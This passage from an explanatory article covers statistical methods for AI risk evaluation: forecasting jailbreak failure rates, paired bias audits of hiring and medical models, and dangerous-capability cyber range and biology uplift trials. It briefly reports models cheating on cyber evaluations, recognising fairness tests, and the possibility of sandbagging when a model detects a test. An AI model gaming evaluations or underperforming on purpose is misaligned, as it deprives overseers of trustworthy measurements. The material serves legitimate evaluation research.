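Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. That is an improvement, but a developer who relies on one forecast still has about a one-in-three chance of underestimating the risk.

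Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, because researchers can calculate it without sampling any answers. A model can express the same information in many other ways, so this probability understates the chance of a harmful answer. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled answers and counted any that contained a key term. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, although the largest set had only 10,000 prompts.

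The risk also depends on more than the worst prompt, since many small probabilities can make a failure likely even if no prompt stands out. Jones and colleagues forecast the chance of at least one failure separately, by combining the measured probabilities with the extrapolated ones.

### Attackers choose their prompts

To turn per-query probabilities into a failure rate, a developer needs to know how common each prompt is. If *Q(t)* is again the probability that a use involves prompt *t*, and *f(t)* is that prompt's failure probability, then

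p = sum of Q(t) × f(t) over all prompts t

A developer can use importance sampling to measure *f(t)* precisely and still learn nothing about *Q(t)*. Wu and Hilton assume a distribution of prompts that they can write down. Jones and colleagues assume that prompts in the test and in use come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. Even a perfect estimate under these assumptions could be far below the failure rate for an attacker who does adapt.

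Angell and colleagues' experiment suggests how much rewording a request can change its failure probability. They had another model rewrite 309 of their harmful requests 25 times each, without changing the meaning or adding a deliberate attack. One request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated failure probability of about 1 in 8 million on Llama-3.1-8B. The rewording most likely to produce a harmful answer did so with a probability of 28%. An attacker who found that wording would need about four attempts, on average, to get a harmful answer. The forecast for the original wording would still be correct, but it would not predict how often this attacker succeeds.

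They also accurately predicted the worst cases among 70% of the rewordings, using estimates for the other 30%. The random split probably put rewordings of most requests in both groups, which makes this an easier test than predicting the response to new requests. The predictions were also for prompts from the same source, not for prompts that somebody had picked because they worked.

A developer can allow for some change in the population. If no prompt is more than *c* times as common among attackers as in the assumed distribution, the attackers' failure rate is at most *c* times the estimate. If the estimate is one in a million and *c* is 1,000, the rate is at most 0.1%. But a prompt that works can become billions of times more common once someone publishes it, which makes the limit useless.

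Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution wide enough to give every possible prompt some probability. If the failure rate were lower than the probability of the least likely prompt, a deterministic model could not fail on any prompt, whoever chose it. An estimate that low would be as good as a proof if it were certain to be accurate. However, their models use 48,262 different tokens, so any particular prompt of 100 random tokens has a probability of about 1 in 10^468, and they tested their methods only on probabilities down to one in a billion.

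Jones and colleagues' forecasts work better for customers than for attackers, because customers mostly don't choose prompts to make the model fail. A developer can update a forecast with recent conversations as customers' habits change. For attackers, the hours of expert work needed to find a jailbreak are a more useful measure than the probability of drawing one at random.

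## Bias audits: from one unequal pair to a group difference

A judge can often tell from one answer whether a model has given instructions for a weapon, but bias is harder to see that way. If a hiring tool rejects an applicant called Jamal, the rejection looks the same whether his name or his work history caused it. The tester needs to know whether the tool would also have rejected the same application under another name.

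### The paired audit

In a *paired audit*, the tester submits two applications that are identical except for a detail, usually the applicant's name, that signals race, sex or another protected characteristic, and compares the decisions. Economists developed the method to study human employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, and those with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Language models are easier to audit because the tester can submit the two versions in separate conversations, so neither decision affects the other.

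Both versions may succeed, both may fail, or only one may succeed. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the White-coded name succeeds, *c* the number in which only the Black-coded name does, and *n* the number of pairs. Then

gap in success rates = (b − c) / n

share of unequal pairs = (b + c) / n

One unequal pair is an existence proof. If the tester reruns the pair and gets the same two decisions, the name changed the outcome, which refutes any claim that the tool ignores names. But the pair doesn't show which group the tool disadvantages overall, since the next unequal pair may go the other way. It also doesn't show that the tool was responding to race. Names also suggest social class, and a model may react oddly to one particular name, so a careful tester uses several names for each group.

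### 953 pairs against 443

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) audited 14 models in this way. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of candidates for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in name. Each model had to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview.

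In 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, accepted only the candidate with the White-coded name 953 times and only the candidate with the Black-coded name 443 times. The difference is 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. The model gave both candidates the same answer in the other 22,628 pairs.

*McNemar's test* checks whether a split as uneven as 953 to 443 could easily be chance. If neither group had an advantage overall, each unequal pair would be equally likely to go either way, and 1,396 of them should split into about 698 each. The test statistic is

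χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

Chance would give a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and a value near 185 practically never. The formula treats the pairs as independent, but each advertisement was used for four pairs, so Gao and colleagues also resampled whole advertisements. This gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points. Assuming independent pairs would have given almost the same interval, so the clustering hardly mattered here.

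The same test works for any comparison on identical inputs. OpenAI uses it to compare versions of a model and found that a drop in GPT-5.5 Instant's safety score for gore, from 0.867 to 0.703, was statistically significant.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-coded names. Nine favoured Black-coded names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and seven of those gaps remained significant after a correction for testing 14 models. The other four models had no clear gap. The table compares GPT-3.5-turbo with four later models. Its third and fifth columns are calculated from the published counts.

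| Model | Only White-coded / only Black-coded name accepted | Unequal pairs | Gap, in points | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 / 443 | 5.8% | 2.12 for White-coded names | 185.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 1,460 / 2,183 | 15.2% | 3.01 for Black-coded names | 143.1 |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 1,382 / 1,421 | 11.7% | 0.16, not significant | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 / 904 | 7.4% | 0.14, not significant | 0.6 |
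| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 193 / 354 | 2.3% | 0.67 for Black-coded names | 46.8 |

GPT-5.4-mini gave unequal answers more often than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but those answers favoured each group almost equally often. Gemma-4-31B had the fewest unequal pairs of all 14 models and still had a clear gap between groups. Someone shown ten unequal pairs from each model would therefore learn little about which models favour a group. Names can still harm applicants when the gap is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini turned down only the Black-coded candidate in 871 pairs, and those candidates gain nothing from the 904 pairs in which it turned down only the other candidate.

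The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points, and two had no clear gap. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between model generations and suggest that changes in training after 2023 caused it. The later results are consistent enough to take seriously, but Gao and colleagues included only one model from the older generation and did not test their explanation.

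### Differences that arise by chance

If a model's answers vary at random, some pairs will be unequal even when names have no effect. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT for five simple projects for "ece", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose ChatGPT chooses each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the man will get engineering and the woman early childhood education, and a rater who sees only one such pair may call it a harmful stereotype. In another quarter, they will get the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues subtract the reversed share from the stereotyped share, which correctly gives zero.

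ChatGPT suggested engineering 95% of the time to a user named Anthony and about half the time to one named Ashley. If we take Ashley's share as exactly half, 47.5% of pairs fit the stereotype and 2.5% reverse it. Subtracting the second share from the first, as with *b* − *c* in the hiring audit, gives a net rate of 45%.

In *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI applied this measure to real requests, replaying them under different names and using GPT-4o as the judge. Names led to harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some domains on older models. Rates were highest for GPT-3.5 Turbo and, among tasks, for requests to write a story. GPT-4o's ratings matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time on gender but less often on race, so the lower rate it found for racial stereotypes may partly reflect cases it missed.

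These figures are for models that are now old, but OpenAI still listed a first-person fairness evaluation in its 2026 system card for GPT-5.5. The 0.1% also differs from jailbreak failure rates because it counts pairs of replies. A real user receives only one of the two, so Ashley can't tell from her own conversation that Anthony would have got different advice.

Subtracting reversed pairs corrects the gap for chance, but not the share of unequal pairs. To correct that share, the tester has to run identical prompts twice and count how often the decision changes. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a clinical agent that changed its action in 8.7% of such reruns, and in 17.9% when the decision was about caution with controlled drugs. If changing a patient's race altered 10% of that agent's decisions about controlled drugs,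 that rate would not be evidence of bias. Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers, so some of the unequal pairs in the hiring audit may also be due to chance.

Young and Matthews looked for differences by race and sex in 24 configurations of 17 models. None of their 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction across the whole set, and the few that remained significant after correction within a single model favoured Black patients. Differences between configurations were much larger. The same White male reference patients got the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration, although some of that spread may come from differences in serving software and prompt format. A hospital that chose the wrong configuration could therefore treat patients badly in every group, even without a difference between groups.

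Their null results also vary in strength. Their data ruled out any difference in pain ratings larger than one point on a ten-point scale, but their smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions.

### How the form of the question changes the result

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether a model looks biased in one format and fair in another. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid had reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests, mostly about hiring, lending and medical triage, to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at once.

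They planned 36 comparisons, covering Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants in each domain and format. Even if there were no real differences, about two of the 36 would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so they corrected for the number of comparisons. None of the 36 was significant after the correction, and the reversal from the charity benchmark did not appear.

List order affected the rankings about as much as demographics did. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 standard deviations for the largest demographic effect, though the data can't establish which effect is larger. An audit that always listed the White-coded name first would have counted some of this advantage as racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided that by placing each race equally often in each position.

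Ranking identical applications side by side was useless as a test. The models gave all four candidates the same rank every time, and they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't show caution about race in particular. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore took their ranking results from disguised sets, in which the résumés differed in quality and each race appeared equally often at each level of quality. The models volunteered that these were fairness tests only 2% of the time.

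Although they had set out to study audit errors, their own audit also produced a false alarm at first. With one reworded instruction, applications with Black-coded names scored 0.32 points lower than those with White-coded names. A paired audit depends entirely on the applications being equal, but a flaw in how they assigned the names had put the Black-coded names on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording against 3.39 for the others. When they compared comparable applications, the effect of the wording fell to −0.01.

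### What the null result excludes

Vohra and Ravikiran built positive controls into the audit by planting disparities of known size in the triage rankings and checking whether their analysis recovered them. The analysis estimated planted disparities of 0.50 and 0.25 at 0.48 and 0.19. It estimated those of 0.10 and 0.05 at 0.08 and 0.03, but with margins of error too wide to distinguish them from zero. The audit would therefore have detected a large disparity, but the ranking penalty in dispute was only 0.067 places. Because the disparities were planted in the rankings, the controls also tested only the analysis, not whether the models had picked up race from the names.

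For small effects, Vohra and Ravikiran relied on an *equivalence test*, in which the tester chooses a margin in advance and checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within it. They set the margin for rankings at 0.067 places, the largest penalty in the charity benchmark. Their first hiring sample was compatible with an effect of up to 0.174 places, so its null result did not exclude a penalty of 0.067. After they added 12,000 more ranked applications, the limit fell to 0.052, which excluded that penalty. They disclose that they decided to extend the sample after seeing the first result. They could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 in triage, so a penalty of 0.067 remains possible in both.

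These findings differ from those of Gao and colleagues. Across Gao's 13 later models, the average gap was about 0.8 points in favour of Black-coded names. Across Vohra and Ravikiran's five models, the gap in yes-or-no hiring decisions was 0.2 points against Black applicants, with an interval from 0.5 points against them to 0.2 points in their favour. That interval excludes Gao's average of 0.8 points.

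Both audits may be right about what they measured. Only one model, Qwen3.5-397B, appears in both. Vohra and Ravikiran used just 12 hiring profiles, under many names, which gave 600 yes-or-no decisions for Black applicants and 600 for White applicants, so a gap of 0.2 percentage points is about one decision. A name can change a decision only if the application is borderline, and the 12 profiles may have included few borderline applications. Gao and colleagues instead generated new candidates for thousands of jobs.

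Ratings can show smaller shifts than yes-or-no decisions, and the two audits' results are closer on ratings. Vohra and Ravikiran found that Black applicants had an average advantage of 0.047 points on the five-point scale, with an advantage in four of the five models. The average was not statistically significant after correction, but they acknowledge that the data also fit a small, consistent advantage. Neither audit found a recent model that clearly favoured White applicants. This is useful evidence about how models judge invented applications, mostly with their reasoning switched off, but weaker evidence about a company's hiring software.

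### Searching for individual cases

Software engineers often want the unequal pairs themselves. In *fairness testing*, which applies debug testing to discrimination, a program searches for two inputs that differ only in a protected characteristic but get different decisions.

Bias is most likely to change decisions near a cut-off. Suppose a tool deducts three points for a certain name and rejects anyone below 70. A candidate who would have scored 90 gets 87 and still passes, but one who would have scored 71 gets 68 and is rejected. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that a simple ratio-based bias score detected biased decisions poorly because it ignored the distance from the cut-off. Measuring how far each decision shifted when the candidate was given the other identity worked better, and the shifts added up to the disparity between the groups.

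That sum works only if it includes the shifts in both directions. A search for discrimination against one group leaves out the cases that favour it. From GPT-5.4-mini's results, one tester could publish the 871 pairs in which only the White-coded candidate got an interview, and another could publish the 904 in which only the Black-coded candidate did. Every case would be genuine, but either list alone would suggest a group bias that the full set doesn't support.

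Searches that start only from good applications can also miss cases where a demographic detail puts an unqualified candidate on the shortlist. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes unqualified candidates too. In its example, with 100 base candidates and five jobs, changes in score and in who made the shortlist stayed within tolerance, but measures of movement within the ranking and of ranking quality gave borderline warnings. One of these warnings concerned the neutral version of the applications, which had no demographic detail added, so a warning from such a system is a reason to investigate and not a finding of bias.

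### Individual treatment and group ratios in law

American law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, from *disparate impact*, in which an apparently neutral procedure disadvantages a group. A reproducible unequal pair built from a rejected person's own application would bear directly on how the tool treated that person. Showing disparate impact requires evidence about groups, usually their selection rates.

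The standard measure is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Under the federal *four-fifths rule*, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of adverse impact. GPT-3.5-turbo would pass easily with a ratio of 0.98. It accepted 91% of candidates overall, including about 92.1% of those with White-coded names and 89.9% of those with Black-coded names. But it rejected candidates with Black-coded names about a quarter more often. The human employers in Boston and Chicago called back so few people that a gap of 3.2 points produced a ratio of about 0.67, which would have failed. In Gao and colleagues' test of sex differences, Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, would have narrowly failed with a ratio of 0.79 for men.

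A tool can also pass a paired audit of names but fail on its impact ratio. If it marks down employment gaps, changing the name will not change the result, but people who have been ill will do worse. Paired audits hold the rest of the application fixed, while impact ratios compare real applicants, whose work histories and qualifications differ. The two methods estimate different quantities, so neither result can replace the other.

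According to *Pramana* (2026), New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates ten business days in advance. The audit must report selection rates and impact ratios for groups, but doesn't have to identify any individual decision as biased.

*Applied and Filtered* (2026) cites a study of 391 covered employers, only 5% of which had posted an audit. Of the posted audits, 96% had impact ratios above 0.80. The paper concludes that the law fails to detect the disparities it was meant to prevent. The figures don't establish this, because the tools could mostly be fair, or employers with bad results could be choosing not to post them. Only about 20 of the 391 employers posted audits, so the 96% figure is weak evidence about the rest.

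A stronger criticism is that a ratio can look good only because it averages over different jobs. Suppose Black and White applicants each split evenly between warehouse and finance jobs. A tool selects 60% of Black and 40% of White applicants for the warehouse, and 40% of Black and 60% of White applicants for finance. Each group has an overall selection rate of 50%, so the combined ratio is 1.0, even though the ratio for Black applicants in finance is 0.67.

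*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found this kind of masking in real data from one vendor. The study covered 4 million applications for 1,700 positions, as Dunham (2026) reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. When the researchers applied the four-fifths rule to each position separately, 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to at least one position where the tool had an adverse impact on their group. Many of those Black applicants may have advanced, or would have failed anyway, so 26% is not the share of Black applicants the tool wrongly rejected.

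Splitting the data by position also makes the results more sensitive to chance. If a position has 15 applicants from each of two groups and the tool selects six from one and eight from the other, that difference of two people puts the ratio at 0.75, below the threshold. The study therefore also reports results corrected for the number of positions tested.

### The Workday case

The best-known American lawsuit over AI hiring tools, *Mobley v. Workday*, depends mainly on group evidence. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, says employers using Workday's software turned him down for more than 100 positions, and he alleges disparate impact by race, age and disability. The rejections are not existence proofs of bias, because nobody knows how the same applications would have fared under another name or age.

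On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the disputed claims to proceed, including one that the software uses signs of illness, such as gaps in employment, to screen people out. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she ruled on whether the plaintiffs had adequately alleged their claims and followed the proper procedure. She did not find that the software was biased. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

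According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), Workday replied that its technology looks only at job qualifications and not at protected traits. A single reproducible unequal pair could refute that statement. A low impact ratio could support a disparate-impact claim, but it could not refute Workday's statement, because the groups might differ in the qualifications the software measures.

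Outsiders have had trouble getting either kind of evidence. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman and colleagues) describes a May 2026 order that let Workday withhold its bias-testing data because its lawyers had curated the data to give legal advice. The court also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, finding that the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled it.

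In November 2026, Workday asked the judge to reject the proposed class action and break up a group of more than 15,000 people suing over age. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, because the data didn't include it, and had declined to give an opinion on causation. Workday also says that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and unanswered applications at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. That comparison would be informative if it gave rejection rates for similar applicants at both sets of employers, but neither side can get those rates from the accounts of people who joined a lawsuit. The judge is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

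## Dangerous-capability tests: one success, a success rate and a finding of inability

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model could do if somebody wanted it to cause harm, such as breaking into a company's network or guiding a beginner through producing a virus, whereas a bias audit examines decisions a tool makes in its ordinary work. In a capability test, the failure that worries testers is the model succeeding at the task.

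One success can settle whether a model has an ability. If it breaks into a test network once, it can break into that network under those conditions, however often it fails afterwards. But testers have to check that the success was genuine, because a model that reaches the goal through a shortcut may lack the skill the test was meant to detect. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers need a success rate to judge how far an attacker could rely on the model, or what a successful attack would cost. Repeated failure is the hardest result to interpret, because the model may have an ability that the testers failed to bring out.

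### Three successes in ten runs

AISI tests hacking ability on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026). GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 runs, gentic.news reports.

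Both results prove the ability equally well, since one finished run would have been enough. But they are poor estimates of the success rate. The exact 95% interval for the true rate is about 7% to 65% for Mythos Preview and 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5. The intervals mostly overlap, so the scores don't show which model is better at this attack. Mythos Preview's interval also includes 50%, so its score doesn't show whether it usually succeeds or usually fails.

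If the two models' true success rates were 30% and 20%, AISI would need about 290 runs per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one full-length run with Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so the 580 runs for both models would cost about $49,000. A government could afford that, but it is a lot to spend on ranking two models on one network.

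The width of the interval matters more for estimating what an attack costs. An attacker who can keep trying needs 1/*p* runs, on average, for one success. For Mythos Preview that is anywhere from 1.5 to 15 runs, so if each run cost $100, a successful attack might cost anywhere from $150 to $1,500. This calculation assumes that failed attempts do no harm to the attacker, which was true on The Last Ones because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. If a company notices the first attempt and shuts the attacker out, the relevant figure is the chance of success on a single run.

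More runs on The Last Ones would narrow the interval for that network, but even a thousand would not give the success rate for companies in general. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems once given access, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

In April Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. AISI warned that this didn't show the model was weak at industrial hacking, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. AISI reported that by May a newer version had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time by chance. The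 successes on Cooling Tower prove that the newer version could complete it, but they don't prove that the older one couldn't, because a model that succeeds in one run out of five on average has an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row.

Epoch AI, a research group, attributes part of the disagreement about Mythos Preview to these two versions. Some people thought the model was hardly better than GPT-5.5 at hacking. That was about right for the early version, and some of the benchmark results available to them came from that version.

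### Twelve out of twelve

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results for its hardest range, Zero Energy. AISI had planted weak points in earlier ranges for the models to find, but its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no planted weak points. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps. The model started on a machine connected to the network, without a password for it, and had to gain administrative control of the research department's systems.

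GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and its twelfth stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The table gives exact 95% intervals, calculated from the counts.

| Range and month of report | Model | Runs solved | 95% interval |
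|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones, April | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| The Last Ones, May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Cooling Tower, May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

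A dozen runs can easily distinguish a model that always succeeds from one that always fails, though not a 20% success rate from a 30% one. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, a split this clean between Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra would occur by chance about once in 455 times. Sol's failures are also a useful check on the range, because they show that it was not easy even for a strong model.

The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, refers to a run that lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five-hour run is an existence proof that the model can finish the test that fast, which a company should consider when planning how quickly it has to notice an intruder. The median is a better estimate of what an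 attacker would normally spend.

The conditions were kinder to the models than a real company would be. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, so the results do not describe what ordinary customers could get the models to do.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to the attack.
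- Some of the protections built into Windows were off, because they worked badly in the simulation.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

Repeating the test doesn't make up for the router mistake, because all the runs shared it. Twelve successes show that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably take over this network as AISI set it up, but not how often it would have succeeded against the intended design. Zorz also reports AISI's view that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could each have improved the results. The measured rate is therefore a lower bound on what the models could do to this network with more help, but not on what they could do to a network that somebody is defending.

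### Solved at least once

Testers with many tasks often count how many the model solved at least once. Irregular, a security company, worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on small tasks in three areas of hacking. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 20 of 22 tasks at least once. Its average success rate was 100% in network attacks and in finding and exploiting software flaws, but 52% in evasion, or avoiding detection, so both unsolved tasks must have been in evasion. The count of 20 out of 22 doesn't show how much less reliable the model was at evasion than in the other two areas.

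The gap was wider on Irregular's longer scenarios, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in 9 of 10 but had an average success rate of 59%. The first figure counts existence proofs, and the second is closer to what an attacker could expect from one attempt at a randomly chosen scenario.

As with jailbreaks, an at-least-once count depends on the number of attempts, and Irregular's summary omits how many each task received.

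Irregular's largest suite has 226 challenges on real software and hardware, again without planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular had labelled the challenges by predicted difficulty, but GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "hard" ones and only 30% of the "medium" ones. Testers who try to save effort by starting with easy tasks and stopping when the model fails may therefore miss supposedly harder tasks that it can solve.

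Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, "elite", and Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. In AISI's test, the same model broke into a hardened network in every completed run. The two results are compatible because the targets, budgets and starting access differed. But anyone who read Irregular's conclusion as a general limit on the model would have been wrong about Zero Energy.

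### Failures that more effort turns into successes

*Elicitation* is how testers bring out a model's abilities, using prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing time. The simplest method is to let the model work for longer. AISI capped runs on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the cap, so its success rate of 3 out of 10 applies to runs with that cap. AISI has also found that raising such caps changes how fast the most advanced models seem to be improving.

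Zero Energy shows how much a token cap can affect results. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped each run at 50 million, the cap it uses for some of its individual hacking tasks, at least half of the 12 successes would have been recorded as failures, unless the model had used fewer tokens under the limit.

Small shortcomings in a test can compound. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, consider nine aspects of a test set-up, such as the tools, the prompts and whether the model may reason before it answers. If a tester gets 90% of the possible performance on each aspect and the losses multiply, only 39% of that performance is left. They caution that the aspects interact in practice, so the 39% is an illustration, not an estimate.

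Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 academic papers that tested language models. The typical paper used models well behind the best available, and about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Only 21% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun the tests, so nobody knows how many of the conclusions would change with a current model and better tools. When such a paper concludes that AI cannot do something, a regulator should read it as a result for one model in one configuration.

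A refusal can also be mistaken for inability. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and AISI got around this by retrying a few times. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should test each model with and without its safeguards. Testing without them shows roughly what an attacker could do after jailbreaking or stealing the model. They write that even this gives only a lower bound on the risk, because testers can't always elicit everything a model can do.

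Deliberate underperformance, or *sandbagging*, is a different problem that more runs cannot solve. Suppose a model can carry out an attack but holds back whenever it recognises a test. A thousand failures would give an upper bound of 0.3% on its success rate, but that bound would apply only to runs in which the model holds back, not to an attacker's runs. Testers therefore need ways to detect sandbagging, and AISI has evaluated ten of them.

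### Claiming that a model can't

Developers would like to make an *inability argument*, which holds that a model is safe because it couldn't do the harm even if somebody tried to make it do so. This appeals to them because the model's safety then doesn't depend on its safeguards. In November 2024, AISI published a template for inability arguments about hacking. To make one, a developer has to show that the test tasks cover the dangerous activity, that the model failed them, and that the testers tried at least as hard as an attacker would, which is usually the weakest part of the argument.

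A critic can always reply that a better prompt or a longer run would have succeeded. Taken to its limit, this becomes the kind of unfalsifiable claim that Herley objected to. The developer can avoid the stalemate by making a narrower claim of inability, for instance that nobody spending less than $10,000 on this model could take over a network like Zero Energy within a year. A critic could refute that with one success within those limits. The deadline matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw them after release and people can keep improving their tools long afterwards.

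Failure to finish a task is stronger evidence of inability when a model can't complete the first few steps, even with a large budget, than when it regularly gets halfway. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones in April, but it completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview. The step at which a model stops doesn't show why it failed. AISI notes that the model may lack the hacking skill for the next step or may lose track of a long plan.

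Sometimes a developer can't argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for hacking if, for example, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. That is a weaker claim than saying the model had reached it, but it was enough to rule out an argument from inability. Constantin reports that OpenAI later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the Critical rating, and that AISI considers its results on Zero Energy to support that rating for both models.

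### How much a model helps people

In AISI's range tests the models worked alone, but many worries about biological weapons concern a person who does the laboratory work and asks a model for advice. Testers study this with *uplift trials*, which compare people with access to AI to people without it.

A single success is much less informative here, because a novice who completes a difficult experiment with a chatbot might also have managed with a search engine. In a bias audit, the tester can submit the same application under two different names, but a person who repeats eight weeks of laboratory work already knows what they learned the first time. An uplift trial therefore estimates an average effect across groups of people.

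*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of the time, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

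The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of 77 people in the AI group completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore compatible with AI having cut the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. Only nine people finished, and two more in the AI group would have put that group ahead.

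Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, a ratio of about 2.1. The interval includes this ratio, so the trial did not rule out the effect it was designed to find. The tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

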